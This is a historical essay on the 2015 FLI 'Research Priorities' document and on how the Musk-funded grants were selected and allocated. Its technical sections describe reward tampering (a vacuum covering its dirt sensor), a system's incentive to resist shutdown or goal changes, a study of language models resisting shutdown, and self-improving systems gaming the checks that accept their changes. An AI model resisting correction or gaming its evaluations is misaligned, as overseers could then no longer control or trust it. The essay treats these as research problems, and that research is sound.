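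The form of a verification theorem shows how verification and validity are related. The theorem states that if the environment satisfies φ, then behaviour satisfies ψ, where φ stands for assumptions about the world and ψ for the requirements. Even if the proof is correct, the system can still do harm if φ is false. For example, a proof that a car stays in its lane might assume that the camera can see the lane markings, which would be false if snow covered them. The system can also do harm if ψ is a bad requirement, as it was for the vacuum cleaner. The two problems can combine when behaviour that satisfies ψ is harmless under φ but harmful in the world as it is.

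No proof can rule out that the formal requirement ψ is bad, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark add that people who verify software often find correct specifications harder to write than correct code.

### Why learning makes verification harder

Programmers who verify ordinary software know exactly what kind of machine it will run on, but a robot's designers know only part of the world it will operate in. They can prove only that the robot acts correctly given the information it has. They can also have it learn what they could not program in advance, but then much of the behaviour they want to check is no longer specified in the code. Someone could prove that a program correctly implements a reinforcement learning algorithm and still know very little about what the trained system will do.

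Statistical learning theory offers a weaker kind of guarantee, called "probably approximately correct". The priorities document refers to such bounds without giving one. The standard example, as set out in the University of Illinois course notes *Lecture 24* (2025), applies to a learner that chooses from a finite set H of possible rules and finds one that fits all m of its training examples. If

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

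then with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule will be wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new cases. Here |H| is the number of rules in the set.

To prove the bound, we call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it gets m independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the data is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, which is no larger than |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

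Suppose an error rate of one in a hundred is acceptable (ε = 0.01), the designers want 99.9 per cent confidence (δ = 0.001), and writing down a rule takes a million bits, so that |H| is 2 to the power 1,000,000. Then ln|H| is about 693,147 and ln(1/δ) is about 6.9, and their sum divided by 0.01 is about 69 million examples. Nearly all of that comes from the size of H. Reducing δ to one in a million would add only about 700 examples. But a million bits can hold only 31,250 weights of 32 bits each, which was a tiny neural network even in 2015. For 60 million weights, a normal size for image recognition by then, the bound is about 133 billion examples.

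Networks of that size learned well from far less data. The bound covers the worst case, so a system trained on a smaller sample may still work, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The theorem also assumes that some rule in H is exactly right and that the learner finds one that makes no mistakes on the training data. Without a perfect rule, the same notes give a bound of (1/2ε²)(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) examples for keeping the error on new cases within ε of the error on the training data. With the first set of numbers, that is about 3.5 billion examples.

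The examples must also be independent draws from one distribution, and new cases must come from that same distribution. In 2013, Yudkowsky would not grant Steinhardt this assumption for a superintelligent system acting in the world. The assumption is part of φ, and it fails when the distribution shifts. Even when it holds, all mistakes count equally towards an error rate of one per cent, so a self-driving car could stay well under that rate while making its few mistakes around children.

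Russell, Dewey and Tegmark said that such theorems assumed "somewhat unrealistic" settings and required prohibitively large samples. They mentioned some work on verifying neural networks and on "partial programs", in which a designer fixes part of an agent's behaviour and lets it learn the rest. They thought much work remained before anyone could be highly confident that a learning agent would learn to meet its design criteria in realistic conditions.

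### The long-term priorities

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" makes a case for long-term research that depends on a non-negligible chance that, in the foreseeable future, AI will learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. It does not estimate this chance, but argues that few researchers would confidently call it negligible, given the record of such predictions. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The story is a good reason to distrust confident dismissals, but it does not make human-level AI more likely, since experts have also predicted things that never happened.

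*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* then returns to the same four areas. Under verification, it raises the problem of systems that modify or improve themselves, possibly many times in a row. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a more capable successor with the same policy. It can't predict the successor's decisions, so it needs to know in general that whatever the successor proves is true.

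If the agent and its successor use the same formal system, the agent must prove inside that system that the system's own theorems are true. Such a proof would also show that the system is consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot produce this proof. It can verify a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, credits this result to Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. He also objects to the whole approach because an agent's proofs about the world rest on assumed probabilities, so he thinks they are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

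Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, suggests partial ways around the obstacle, such as letting the successor think but not act, or restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. He also refers to constructions in which an infinite sequence of agents can each justify activating the next without their powers of proof falling below a fixed level. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cite Weaver, but say it is not yet clear whether or how anyone can overcome the problem, or whether other verification methods will run into similar problems.

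"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses learning mostly in its section on long-term validity. A system may learn a human concept well enough for its training data and then apply it very differently in a radically new context. The paper proposed that machine learning researchers study which unexpected generalisations would be most dangerous in a very capable system, and noted that little such work existed. If a system could learn some concepts reliably, designers could use those concepts to define its tasks and limits.

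"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" next covers the open problems in the theory of reasoning and decision that filled most of MIRI's technical agenda, and then the problem of specifying values. Writing down everything people care about is probably not practical. Even a utility function for a body of law is far beyond anyone's ability, and it would work badly, because legislators assume that people will interpret the law flexibly and already share its background values. Reinforcement learning avoids the need to write everything down, but a sophisticated agent may try to manipulate its reward signal. If the vacuum cleaner's reward came from a dirt sensor, for example, it could earn as much by covering the sensor as by cleaning the floor. This is similar to Goodhart's law in economics, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

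"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" therefore suggests that machines might learn values while they run. It says that inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns values by observing a person, "may offer a viable approach". It describes that person as "rational or nearly rational", which is a strong assumption about people. It also briefly mentions other approaches, including preference learning, a statistical method that makes different assumptions about the person.

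For security, the research priorities document proposed building containers for AI systems whose designers had not solved the problems of validity and control. It predicted that AI would make cyberattacks more effective, but suggested that cryptography favoured the defenders.

The arguments of Bostrom and MIRI are plainest in the discussion of control. A system that chooses whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it. If it has a 90 per cent chance of success while running and none once someone switches it off, staying on is the better option, even without a fear of death. It would resist having its goals changed for the same reason. A corrigible system does not resist being corrected, repurposed or switched off. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI and Stuart Armstrong of FHI. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark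 thought both theoretical and practical work on such systems looked tractable.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also notes that most tasks are easier with more resources and fewer disruptions, so a system may pursue those too. It suggests studying goals of limited scope and running experiments on simple systems that show such behaviour. It discusses the possibility of an intelligence explosion last, and begins by quoting the AAAI panel's overall scepticism about it.

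### Where the material came from

The document credits János Kramár and Richard Mallah, who both worked with FLI, with major input to the first version. It also thanks eighteen other people by name for feedback. Five were machine learning researchers, by the grouping used for the San Juan participants: Dietterich, George, Hassabis, Osborne and Kaelbling (who had not attended). Muehlhauser was the only one from MIRI. None of the eighteen came from FHI, though Dewey, one of the authors, did. Oxford's page for the January version names only Dewey, and a listing from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) uses the words "technical agenda author". Neither is good evidence of who wrote most of the document, because institutions naturally list work under their own people.

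The references show the mixture more clearly. The table below sorts the 86 works cited in the December version by the part where each first appears. A work counts as from MIRI or FHI if at least one author was based there, and as about learning if its title refers to machine learning, neural networks, preference learning, or agents that learn or adapt.

| Part of the document | Works first cited | From MIRI or FHI | About learning |
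|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Economics | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Law and ethics | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Short-term computer science | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Long-term priorities | 35 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 86 | 10 | 11 |

The two groups' totals are almost equal, but their works appear in different parts of the document. All ten works from MIRI and FHI are in the long-term part, where they are the sources for the Gödel obstacle, decision theory, the difficulty of specifying values, and corrigibility. Eight have authors from MIRI and two are by Bostrom. Muehlhauser (2015), in *February 2015 Newsletter*, told MIRI's supporters that the letter cited several MIRI papers, but the citations are in the attachment, so a signatory could have missed them.

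Of the eight works on learning cited in the short-term section, three use machine learning to find malware, intruders or faulty code. Three more are about verifying neural networks, and the newest of these is from 2010, before deep learning became the dominant approach in vision and speech. Nothing in the list is about deep learning, and the term does not appear in the text. By a rough count, a tenth of the text concerns learning systems. This is remarkably little for a document that Hassabis had commented on and that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio endorsed by signing the letter.

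FLI also produced a longer companion, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (web page dated 2016). It addresses "potential grantees", so FLI probably wrote it for the 2015 grant competition. The survey acknowledges MIRI's technical agenda and a workshop in Oxford that expanded on it. It is also franker than the priorities document about the limits of proofs. It says that formal verification might be too expensive for the teams closest to building superintelligence, and that the best practical step might be to improve ordinary software, such as popular machine learning libraries.

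### What changed between January and December

The January draft has nearly the same structure as the printed version and cites the same ten works from MIRI and FHI, but it has 95 references in all. The main technical cut was a sentence, with two references, about making strong statements on the performance of machine learning algorithms. The long-term part of the printed version still refers to strong guarantees for machine learning as an area "we highlighted" earlier, although that passage was removed. The printed version also omits three references on machine ethics, one on probabilistic computing and a petition against autonomous weapons. The last two of the nine missing works seem to have been dropped by mistake, because its text still discusses them.

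In January, the authors described inverse reinforcement learning as assuming that the person being observed was a reinforcement learner. By December, they had changed this to a rational or nearly rational actor. They had also first asked how to distribute responsibility when autonomous weapons join a chain of command, and now asked how to keep it attached to particular people. They added a question about whether oppressors and terrorists would favour these weapons.

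The tone changed most at the end. The draft closes with the hope that AI will be "aligned with human interests". The printed version rejects the charge that its agenda is anti-AI and says that AI researchers have a duty to ensure that their work has beneficial effects.

### Which items mattered for trained models

Corrigibility moved from theory into experiments. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites the 2015 corrigibility paper alongside a 2025 study in which unfinished tasks led some leading language models to resist shutdown. This resembles the behaviour predicted in the priorities document, though the cause may be simpler than a plan to stay running. Another work cited in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* examines the causes. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what influences language models' behaviour, also cites the corrigibility paper. MIRI developed corrigibility for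 idealised agents that nobody could build, so its origin in abstract theory was a poor guide to whether people who train models would need it.

Reward manipulation has since become an everyday engineering problem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers AI systems that propose changes to themselves while an automatic check decides whether to accept each change. Once such a system can anticipate the check, it can aim to pass it instead of actually improving. The paper describes this failure as routine in practice. The vacuum cleaner made the same mistake, but these systems can also look for such loopholes.

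How learned concepts carry over to new contexts also became a field of research. Researchers now call one form of the problem goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but makes it behave wrongly elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies of it, including the 2022 paper "Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals". Developers can write the right requirement and still get a system that has learned something else. The φ and ψ scheme leaves a gap here because it starts from a system proved to satisfy ψ under φ, and the developers of a trained model usually have no such proof.

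The idea behind inverse reinforcement learning, learning what people want, became central. But language models usually learn this from people's judgements of their answers, which is closer to the preference learning that the document mentioned in passing.

Full proofs about learning agents did not become the normal way to make trained models safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with Russell and Tegmark on its steering committee, still has headings for validation, verification and control. But its verification section now includes red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, though this can't prove that the system has none.

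The Gödel obstacle remained a specialist subject. *Embedded Agency* (2019) described results for only limited kinds of decision procedure. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief have the same problem, and proposed two that avoid it. The obstacle has become more relevant as AI systems have begun to modify their own code. Moser and colleagues partly answer the question that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark left open, whether other methods of verification would meet similar problems. They consider any automatic check that always finishes with a yes or a no. A program can contain a copy of the check, run it on itself, and then perform badly if the answer is yes and well if it is no. The check is wrong about this program either way, so no such check can accept every real improvement and reject every false one.

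Designers can regain guarantees by limiting the length of each test and the number of proposals, and then testing everything. But the guarantees apply only to the score those limited tests measure. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, that accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that a small, trusted checker can confirm. It accepted a change that lets a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, because everything that worked before still gave the same result. It refused a change that would have doubled every numerical answer. Language models could supply both the changes and the proofs, because nobody has to trust their source. This is in the spirit of the 2015 verification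 agenda, although an interpreter with exact rules is far easier to verify than a trained network.

Some of what matters most in 2026 is missing from the 2015 priorities document. It covers attacks on software and the use of machine learning to detect them, but not attacks that fool a trained model through its inputs. Casper and colleagues call for defences against hidden instructions that hijack AI agents, tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and safeguards for models that anyone can download and retrain. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark asked how a very capable system might resist its operators, but not how to measure this in a system that behaves differently when tested. FLI's companion survey came closer, with a short section on detecting an intent to deceive.

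## Musk's donation and the selection of projects, January to July 2015

Before the San Juan meeting began, Elon Musk offered to fund a research programme. Tegmark had contacted him after Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014, and Musk agreed to join FLI's scientific advisory board, attend the conference and perhaps fund some research. Tegmark (2017) recalls in *Life 3.0* that on 27 December, six days before the meeting, Musk told him by phone that he did not think a safety programme would work. Musk feared it might create a false sense of security and let reckless researchers forge ahead while giving only lip service to safety. Tegmark stressed the benefits of making the subject mainstream and getting more AI researchers to work on it. After the line went dead, Musk emailed to offer 5 million dollars over three years, adding, "Maybe we should make it $10M?"

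Musk told the participants about his donation on the evening of Sunday 4 January, at the end of the session on the intelligence explosion, but he did not name a sum. SpaceX was about to launch a rocket and try to land its first stage on a ship, and its staff did not want other news about Musk to distract from the launch. FLI used its secrecy rule to keep the donation quiet until afterwards. It announced the donation on 15 January, and Musk tweeted, "It's all fun & games until someone loses an I". Jalopnik included the tweet in an article headlined *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You*, the kind of coverage FLI had hoped to avoid.

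Musk said he was donating because leading AI researchers were saying that AI safety was important. "I agree with them," he said in a statement reproduced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015). FLI made a stronger claim in its July announcement of the winners, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), which said that seeing this widespread agreement had moved Musk to start the programme. The dates don't quite fit, because he made his offer in December, before anyone had signed the letter. The signatures may have confirmed his decision, and they gave him a better public argument than his own warnings, which many AI researchers disliked.

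### The call for proposals

FLI opened an online application system about a week after the announcement. Tegmark and Aguirre could set it up quickly because they had run similar competitions for physics grants for a decade. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about 6 million dollars in a first wave of grants to researchers at universities and other nonprofit institutions. The funded work could last up to three years from 1 September 2015. Project grants of roughly 100,000 to 500,000 dollars would each pay for a small group to work on one problem. Centre grants of roughly 500,000 to 1.5 million dollars would establish AI policy research centres, whose work would include forecasting how AI would develop under different policies.

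FLI required proposals to be about making AI more robust or beneficial, and excluded work that aimed only to make it more capable. It gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then, but accepted work on near-term problems, such as faults in existing software, if solving them was likely to be a first step towards solving long-term ones.

Reviewers were to judge proposals by their expected good per dollar. They would consider scientific merit, the chance of success multiplied by the importance of succeeding, feasibility, the applicants' qualifications, and whether the work would open new lines of research or help someone's career. FLI wanted to fund research that was too long-term, speculative or unfashionable to be funded elsewhere, so it warned that proposals suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for funding from American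 government agencies or company laboratories. Applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject, which made it easier for machine learning researchers to enter.

The eligible subjects followed the priorities document, with education and outreach added. FLI expected very roughly half of the money to go to computer science, 20 per cent to policy, 15 per cent to law, ethics and economics, and 15 per cent to education. CSER (2015) had told its supporters that most of the money would go to technical research, and the expected share for computer science was close to that.

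FLI also limited overheads, the charge a university adds to a grant for buildings and administration, to 15 per cent. American universities often charge the federal government overheads of more than half of a project's direct costs. If a university charges 15 per cent on top of direct costs, a grant of 250,000 dollars leaves about 217,000 for the research. At 55 per cent, the same research would need a grant of about 337,000. The limit left more of Musk's money for research, but applicants had to persuade their institutions to accept it.

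### From the first round to the June panel

Applicants had until 1 March to send an initial proposal with a summary of 300 to 500 words (up to 1,000 for a centre), a draft budget and a CV. One applicant, Kaj Sotala, discussed possible projects in the comments under *Request for proposals for Musk/FLI grants*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Sotala's ideas included studying how machines might learn concepts as people do, what human values are, and what a machine should do with its goals when it discovers that its picture of the world is wrong. FLI would accept several initial proposals from one person but invite only one full proposal. Another forum member guessed that FLI would prefer something close to code. Sotala submitted the project on concepts, for which a paper already existed.

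A panel assembled by FLI screened the initial proposals, and FLI planned to invite the best applicants on about 21 March to submit full proposals. They had until 17 May to write up to fifteen pages, or twenty for a centre, with a detailed budget, a list of their other funding and the names of three referees. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence. In late June a review panel met to rank them and adjust budgets, and FLI announced the results on 1 July. Sotala's project passed both rounds and received 20,000 dollars, a fifth of the approximate minimum FLI had suggested for a project.

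Of nearly 300 applicants, 37 won grants, a success rate of about 12 per cent. The applicants requested a total of 105 million dollars, or about 350,000 each, according to the Future of Life Institute's annual report, *Making a Difference* (2015). The winners received between 6 and 7 per cent of that total. The largest award, 1.5 million dollars, went to Bostrom at Oxford for a policy centre run jointly with Cambridge. Four grants for conferences and education totalled about 449,000 dollars. The remaining 32 grants were for projects and averaged about 149,000 dollars. Ten were below 100,000, and the largest was 342,727.

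Little is public about the people who chose the projects. There were sixteen grant reviewers, according to the annual report, and Tegmark describes the panel as AI professors and other researchers. Dario Amodei, who advised the Open Philanthropy Project, is the only member named in these accounts. It is unclear whether the same sixteen people worked on both rounds. If they did, and two of them read each initial proposal, each person would have read nearly 40 summaries, which is feasible at 500 words each.

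The field was so small that people involved in the competition had ties to one another. Russell and Rossi, who won the two largest project grants, were listed in the January announcement as members of FLI's scientific advisory board. Dewey, who ran the competition for FLI, worked under Bostrom at FHI. None of this shows favouritism. Russell and Rossi were among the most eminent applicants, and FLI promised that its panel would follow expert reviews. But the call does not explain how reviewers should handle conflicts of interest, so outsiders have to take its fairness largely on trust.

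The best outside assessment comes from the Open Philanthropy Project, which saw all the proposals and the panel's written reports. It found that the panel had judged consistently by quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety field. This finding is reassuring but not fully independent. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains Open Philanthropy's decision to add money, discloses that GiveWell's staff had ties to many applicants. Its analyst Nick Beckstead was a friend and former colleague of Dewey. Muehlhauser had left MIRI to work for GiveWell, and Soares shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. FLI's staff also reviewed the account before publication, though they evidently did not remove its criticisms.

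### The Open Philanthropy Project's money

The Open Philanthropy Project followed the competition closely from the start, in case good proposals went unfunded. It considered these the first grants meant specifically to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety, and it wanted applicants to feel their time had been well spent. Howie Lempel, who had been in San Juan, read first-round proposals with Amodei's help. They concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising projects unfunded, and around May Open Philanthropy told FLI that it planned to recommend at least another $1 million.

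In a later review, Open Philanthropy reported that Amodei had also argued for eleven proposals that it thought would otherwise have failed in the first round. Ten of them advanced, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the June meeting and concentrated on the proposals that its contribution would affect. They settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest. *Future of Life Institute*, a grant record from Good Ventures, the foundation that created Open Philanthropy with GiveWell, dates the award to August, after FLI had announced the winners.

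The extra money also solved a problem with Musk's terms, which required FLI to pay out his 6 million dollars at 2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted the same amount each year, and most projects were to start in September 2015, so a one-year project used up first-year money but none from the later years.

If FLI gave 600,000 dollars of the first year's money to one-year projects, 1.4 million would be left for three-year projects. Those cost the same each year, so they could use only 1.4 million a year, or 4.2 million in all. FLI would spend 4.8 million dollars and have 1.2 million that it could not use. Each dollar for a one-year project therefore took three dollars from three-year projects, and each dollar for a two-year project took a dollar and a half, because half of its budget fell in the first year.

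Open Philanthropy could fund short projects without following Musk's rule. It also asked some applicants who wanted one or two years of funding to spread their budgets over a longer period, and many agreed. One short project was AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive and what would follow. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported 49,310 dollars from FLI for one year. Together with a small grant from FHI, this was enough for a part-time researcher until September 2016. Under Musk's rule alone, the FLI grant could have displaced almost 148,000 dollars of three-year research.

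### What went wrong

The project was pleased with the competition overall but listed several faults. Some applicants were unsure what research was eligible, though this is hard to avoid with a new subject. Others did not know whether or when to negotiate the overhead limit with their universities. The schedule was short, and GiveWell thought FLI should have planned further ahead and consulted people who had run such competitions in AI. FLI relied on volunteers, which kept costs down but seemed risky.

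Money also caused friction. Before choosing the second-round applicants, FLI asked the project to estimate its contribution, and gave its own estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality. Lempel and his colleagues read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI's figure implied. They attributed the problem to FLI asking them for money while also helping them judge where money was needed. They blamed themselves for a misunderstanding over the press release in July.

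The most consequential complaint was about budgets. After the first round, FLI told the finalists by email that its reviewers would probably prefer many small projects to a few large ones. It expected a much higher success rate at 250,000 dollars than at 500,000, and a significantly higher one still at 100,000. It wrote, "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget". GiveWell summarised this as advising that proposals under 100,000 dollars were more likely to succeed. The final awards were consistent with the advice, although the panel still gave six projects more than 200,000 dollars each.

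### Why there was so little deep learning

GiveWell thought that some cutting-edge subjects, such as deep learning, were "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. Only one of the thirty-seven project titles mentions a deep network. That project, by Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech, was about how to tell when such a network will be wrong. Titles are a rough guide, but one is a low number for a competition inspired partly by the success of deep learning.

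GiveWell's tentative explanation was that the grants had become too much trouble for the money. Finalists had about eight weeks to write a long proposal for a modest sum, and FLI urged them to ask for less. A group with other funding might reasonably have decided not to submit one. Some proposals that GiveWell considered strong, from leading institutions, did drop out between the rounds.

There is little evidence for this. GiveWell spoke to several applicants who were thinking of withdrawing and raised the concern, but none of them withdrew. It had no opportunity to ask the applicants who did withdraw, and it doesn't say how many there were or how many of their proposals were about deep learning. The email went only to finalists, so it can't be why anyone stayed out of the first round.

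Companies may have hired many of the people who could have written such proposals. Google paid about 650 million dollars for DeepMind, by Tegmark's figure, and by 2015 Hinton, LeCun and Sutskever all worked at least part-time for large companies. The average project grant, spread over three years, was about 50,000 dollars a year, far too little to compete with an industry salary. FLI also aimed the call at nonprofit institutions, though it offered to help other applicants find an organisation to administer a grant. But many professors and doctoral students still worked on deep learning at universities, so salaries explain the absence of the best-known researchers better than the absence of deep learning itself.

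The breadth and wording of the call probably mattered too. FLI expected half of the money to go outside computer science, and its examples within computer science were the four areas from the priorities document, with no mention of deep learning. The email FLI circulated did suggest making machine learning systems easier to interpret, so the subject was plainly eligible. But a deep learning group would have had to think of a project that did more than improve performance, which was the aim of most work in the area. In *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015), Dewey similarly compared company research to making a nuclear reactor more efficient while someone else had to stop it from blowing up. Applicants also had less than six weeks from when the system opened to the first deadline, which is not long to enter a new field.

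A count of deep learning proposals at each stage would help decide between these explanations. If small budgets drove people away, the count should have been fairly high in March and much lower in May. If salaries or the call kept people out, it should have been low from the beginning. A third possibility is that deep learning proposals reached the June panel and lost, either because they were weak or because the reviewers preferred other approaches. Open Philanthropy's later review mentions that some applicants worried about the panel's composition, but not why. FLI published only the winning proposals, and GiveWell said it could not share the rejected ones. Based on the timing alone, the call and a lack of ready-made ideas seem more likely to be the main causes, and pressure on budgets probably further reduced an already small number of applicants.

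### How much money there was

Published totals for the programme range from 6.5 to 11 million dollars, partly because they refer to different things. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced about 7 million dollars over three years from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. The annual report gives 7.1 million, while the Future of Life Institute's current page on the competition, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives 6.5 million. The individual awards in the annual report add up to yet another figure.

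| Total in dollars | Source | What it probably covers |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million | FLI's current programme page | First-round awards; FLI does not explain the lower figure |
| 6,704,830 | Sum of the 37 awards listed in the annual report | Amounts recommended for each project |
| About 7 million | July 2015 announcement | Musk's 6 million plus 1,186,000 from the Open Philanthropy Project, rounded |
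| 7.1 million | Headline figure in the annual report | The same two contributions, which come to 7,186,000 |
| 11 million | Total for the whole programme | Musk's full 10 million plus the 1,186,000 |

The gap of about 400,000 dollars within the annual report has no published explanation. The 6.5 million might be what FLI eventually paid, because grantees were paid in yearly instalments and later ones depended on progress, but this is a guess. FLI spent 2.9 million dollars in 2015, about 2.6 million of it (89 per cent) on these grants. Musk's terms allowed only 2 million a year, so the Open Philanthropy Project's money probably covered much of the rest.

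About 6 million of the 7 million dollars in grants came from Musk's 10 million, though Fortune reported that all of it did. This left 4 million, which Kumar said FLI would keep for the most promising areas. FLI later drew on Musk's original pledge for a second round of grants (Future of Life Institute, 2018).

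## Which of the thirty-seven projects dealt with learning systems

Ten of the thirty-two research projects that FLI chose in 2015 were mainly about learning systems. They received about $1.7 million, a quarter of the money awarded. Learning was a smaller part of seven more projects. Only two researchers planned to work on deep networks, and one of them had the smallest grant of all. The other five of the thirty-seven awards paid for a policy centre, two sets of meetings and two training programmes.

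### The rule

FLI published a lay summary, a technical abstract or both for every award. The sorting below uses only these texts, so it reflects what the researchers planned rather than what they later did.

A learning system is one whose behaviour comes from data or experience. A project is learning-centred if such a system was the main thing the researchers planned to study, or if their main method was to have a machine learn something. It is learning-related if a learning system was one part, tool or setting among several. It is non-learning if the plan did not include one, even if the researchers mentioned learning as background. A project can be learning-centred or learning-related even if its description doesn't use the word "learning", because the classification depends on the work described.

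Abstracts are imperfect evidence, because applicants wrote them to win money from a funder that had ruled out work aimed only at making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy, which co-funded the grants, said in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* that it had become more concerned about proposals that address safety in name but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. This concern is more about how much a project contributed to safety than about whether it involved learning.

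### The thirty-seven awards

The amounts come from the annual report of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which lists a recommended sum for every award. MIRI separately confirmed four of them, for Fallenstein, Grace, Evans and Kumar. The other 28 project amounts come only from FLI, and the sums it eventually paid may differ.

| Lead researcher | Institution | Subject | Dollars | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
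| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Aligning a machine's objectives with human values | 342,727 | Learning-centred |
| Percy Liang | Stanford University | Machine learning that copes with new conditions and detects its own failures | 255,160 | Learning-centred |
| Owain Evans | University of Oxford | Inferring preferences from imperfect human choices | 227,212 | Learning-centred |
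| Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State University | Learning and acting safely when the unexpected happens | 200,000 | Learning-centred |
| Bas Steunebrink | IDSIA, Switzerland | Guiding machines that develop through experience | 196,650 | Learning-centred |
| Brian Ziebart | University of Illinois at Chicago | Cautious predictions under distribution shift | 134,247 | Learning-centred |
| Fuxin Li | Georgia Institute of Technology | Telling when a deep network will be wrong | 121,642 | Learning-centred |
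| Benjamin Rubinstein | University of Melbourne | Testing learning systems for weaknesses to attack | 98,532 | Learning-centred |
| Seth Herd | University of Colorado | Stability of motives in a brain-like network | 98,400 | Learning-centred |
| Kaj Sotala | Theiss Research | Teaching machines human-like moral concepts | 20,000 | Learning-centred |
| Francesca Rossi | University of Padua | Ethical limits on joint decisions by people and machines | 275,000 | Learning-related |
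| Vincent Conitzer | Duke University | Building moral judgement into AI | 200,000 | Learning-related |
| David Parkes | Harvard University | Incentives for large numbers of interacting AIs | 200,000 | Learning-related |
| Daniel Weld | University of Washington | Ethical constraints on planning systems | 200,000 | Learning-related |
| Long Ouyang | Theiss Research | Writing programs from a user's examples | 99,750 | Learning-related |
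| Paul Christiano | University of California, Berkeley | Oversight based on what a person would have done | 50,000 | Learning-related |
| Adrian Weller | University of Cambridge | AI agents that police other AI agents | 50,000 | Learning-related |
| Stefano Ermon | Stanford University | Probabilistic reasoning with guaranteed accuracy | 250,000 | Non-learning, technical |
| Benja Fallenstein | MIRI | Theory of aligned and corrigible agents | 250,000 | Non-learning, technical |
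| André Platzer | Carnegie Mellon University | Faster verification of cars, aircraft and robots | 200,000 | Non-learning, technical |
| Manuela Veloso | Carnegie Mellon University | Robots that explain their actions | 200,000 | Non-learning, technical |
| Alex Aiken | Stanford University | Proofs that inference programs are correct | 100,813 | Non-learning, technical |
| Ramana Kumar | University of Cambridge | Software for agents that reason about themselves | 36,750 | Non-learning, technical |
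| Bart Selman | Cornell University | Computational limits on superhuman AI | 24,950 | Non-learning, technical |
| Michael Wellman | University of Michigan | Trading algorithms and financial stability | 200,000 | Non-learning, other |
| Heather Roff | University of Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | 136,918 | Non-learning, other |
| Michael Wooldridge | University of Oxford | A code of ethics for AI research | 125,000 | Non-learning, other |
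| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Centre for Effective Altruism, Oxford | Choosing between kinds of AI safety work | 119,670 | Non-learning, other |
| Peter Asaro | The New School | Legal liability for autonomous agents | 116,974 | Non-learning, other |
| Seth Baum | Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs | Possible routes to superintelligence | 100,000 | Non-learning, other |
| Michael Webb | Stanford University | Tax and subsidy policy in an automated economy | 76,318 | Non-learning, other |
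| Katja Grace | MIRI | AI Impacts, on when advanced AI might arrive | 49,310 | Non-learning, other |
| Nick Bostrom | University of Oxford | Joint Oxford-Cambridge policy centre | 1,500,000 | Centre |
| Wendell Wallach | Yale University | Workshops on controlling autonomous machines | 180,000 | Conference |
| Anna Salamon | Center for Applied Rationality | Reasoning workshop for AI students | 111,757 | Education |
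| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford University | Summer programme for gifted school students | 88,050 | Education |
| Moshe Vardi | Rice University | Summit on AI and the future of work | 69,000 | Conference |

The totals by class are as follows.

| Class | Awards | Dollars | Share of all money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-centred | 10 | 1,694,570 | 25% |
| Learning-related | 7 | 1,074,750 | 16% |
| Non-learning, technical | 7 | 1,062,513 | 16% |
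| Non-learning, other | 8 | 924,190 | 14% |
| Centre, conference and education | 5 | 1,948,807 | 29% |
| Total | 37 | 6,704,830 | 100% |

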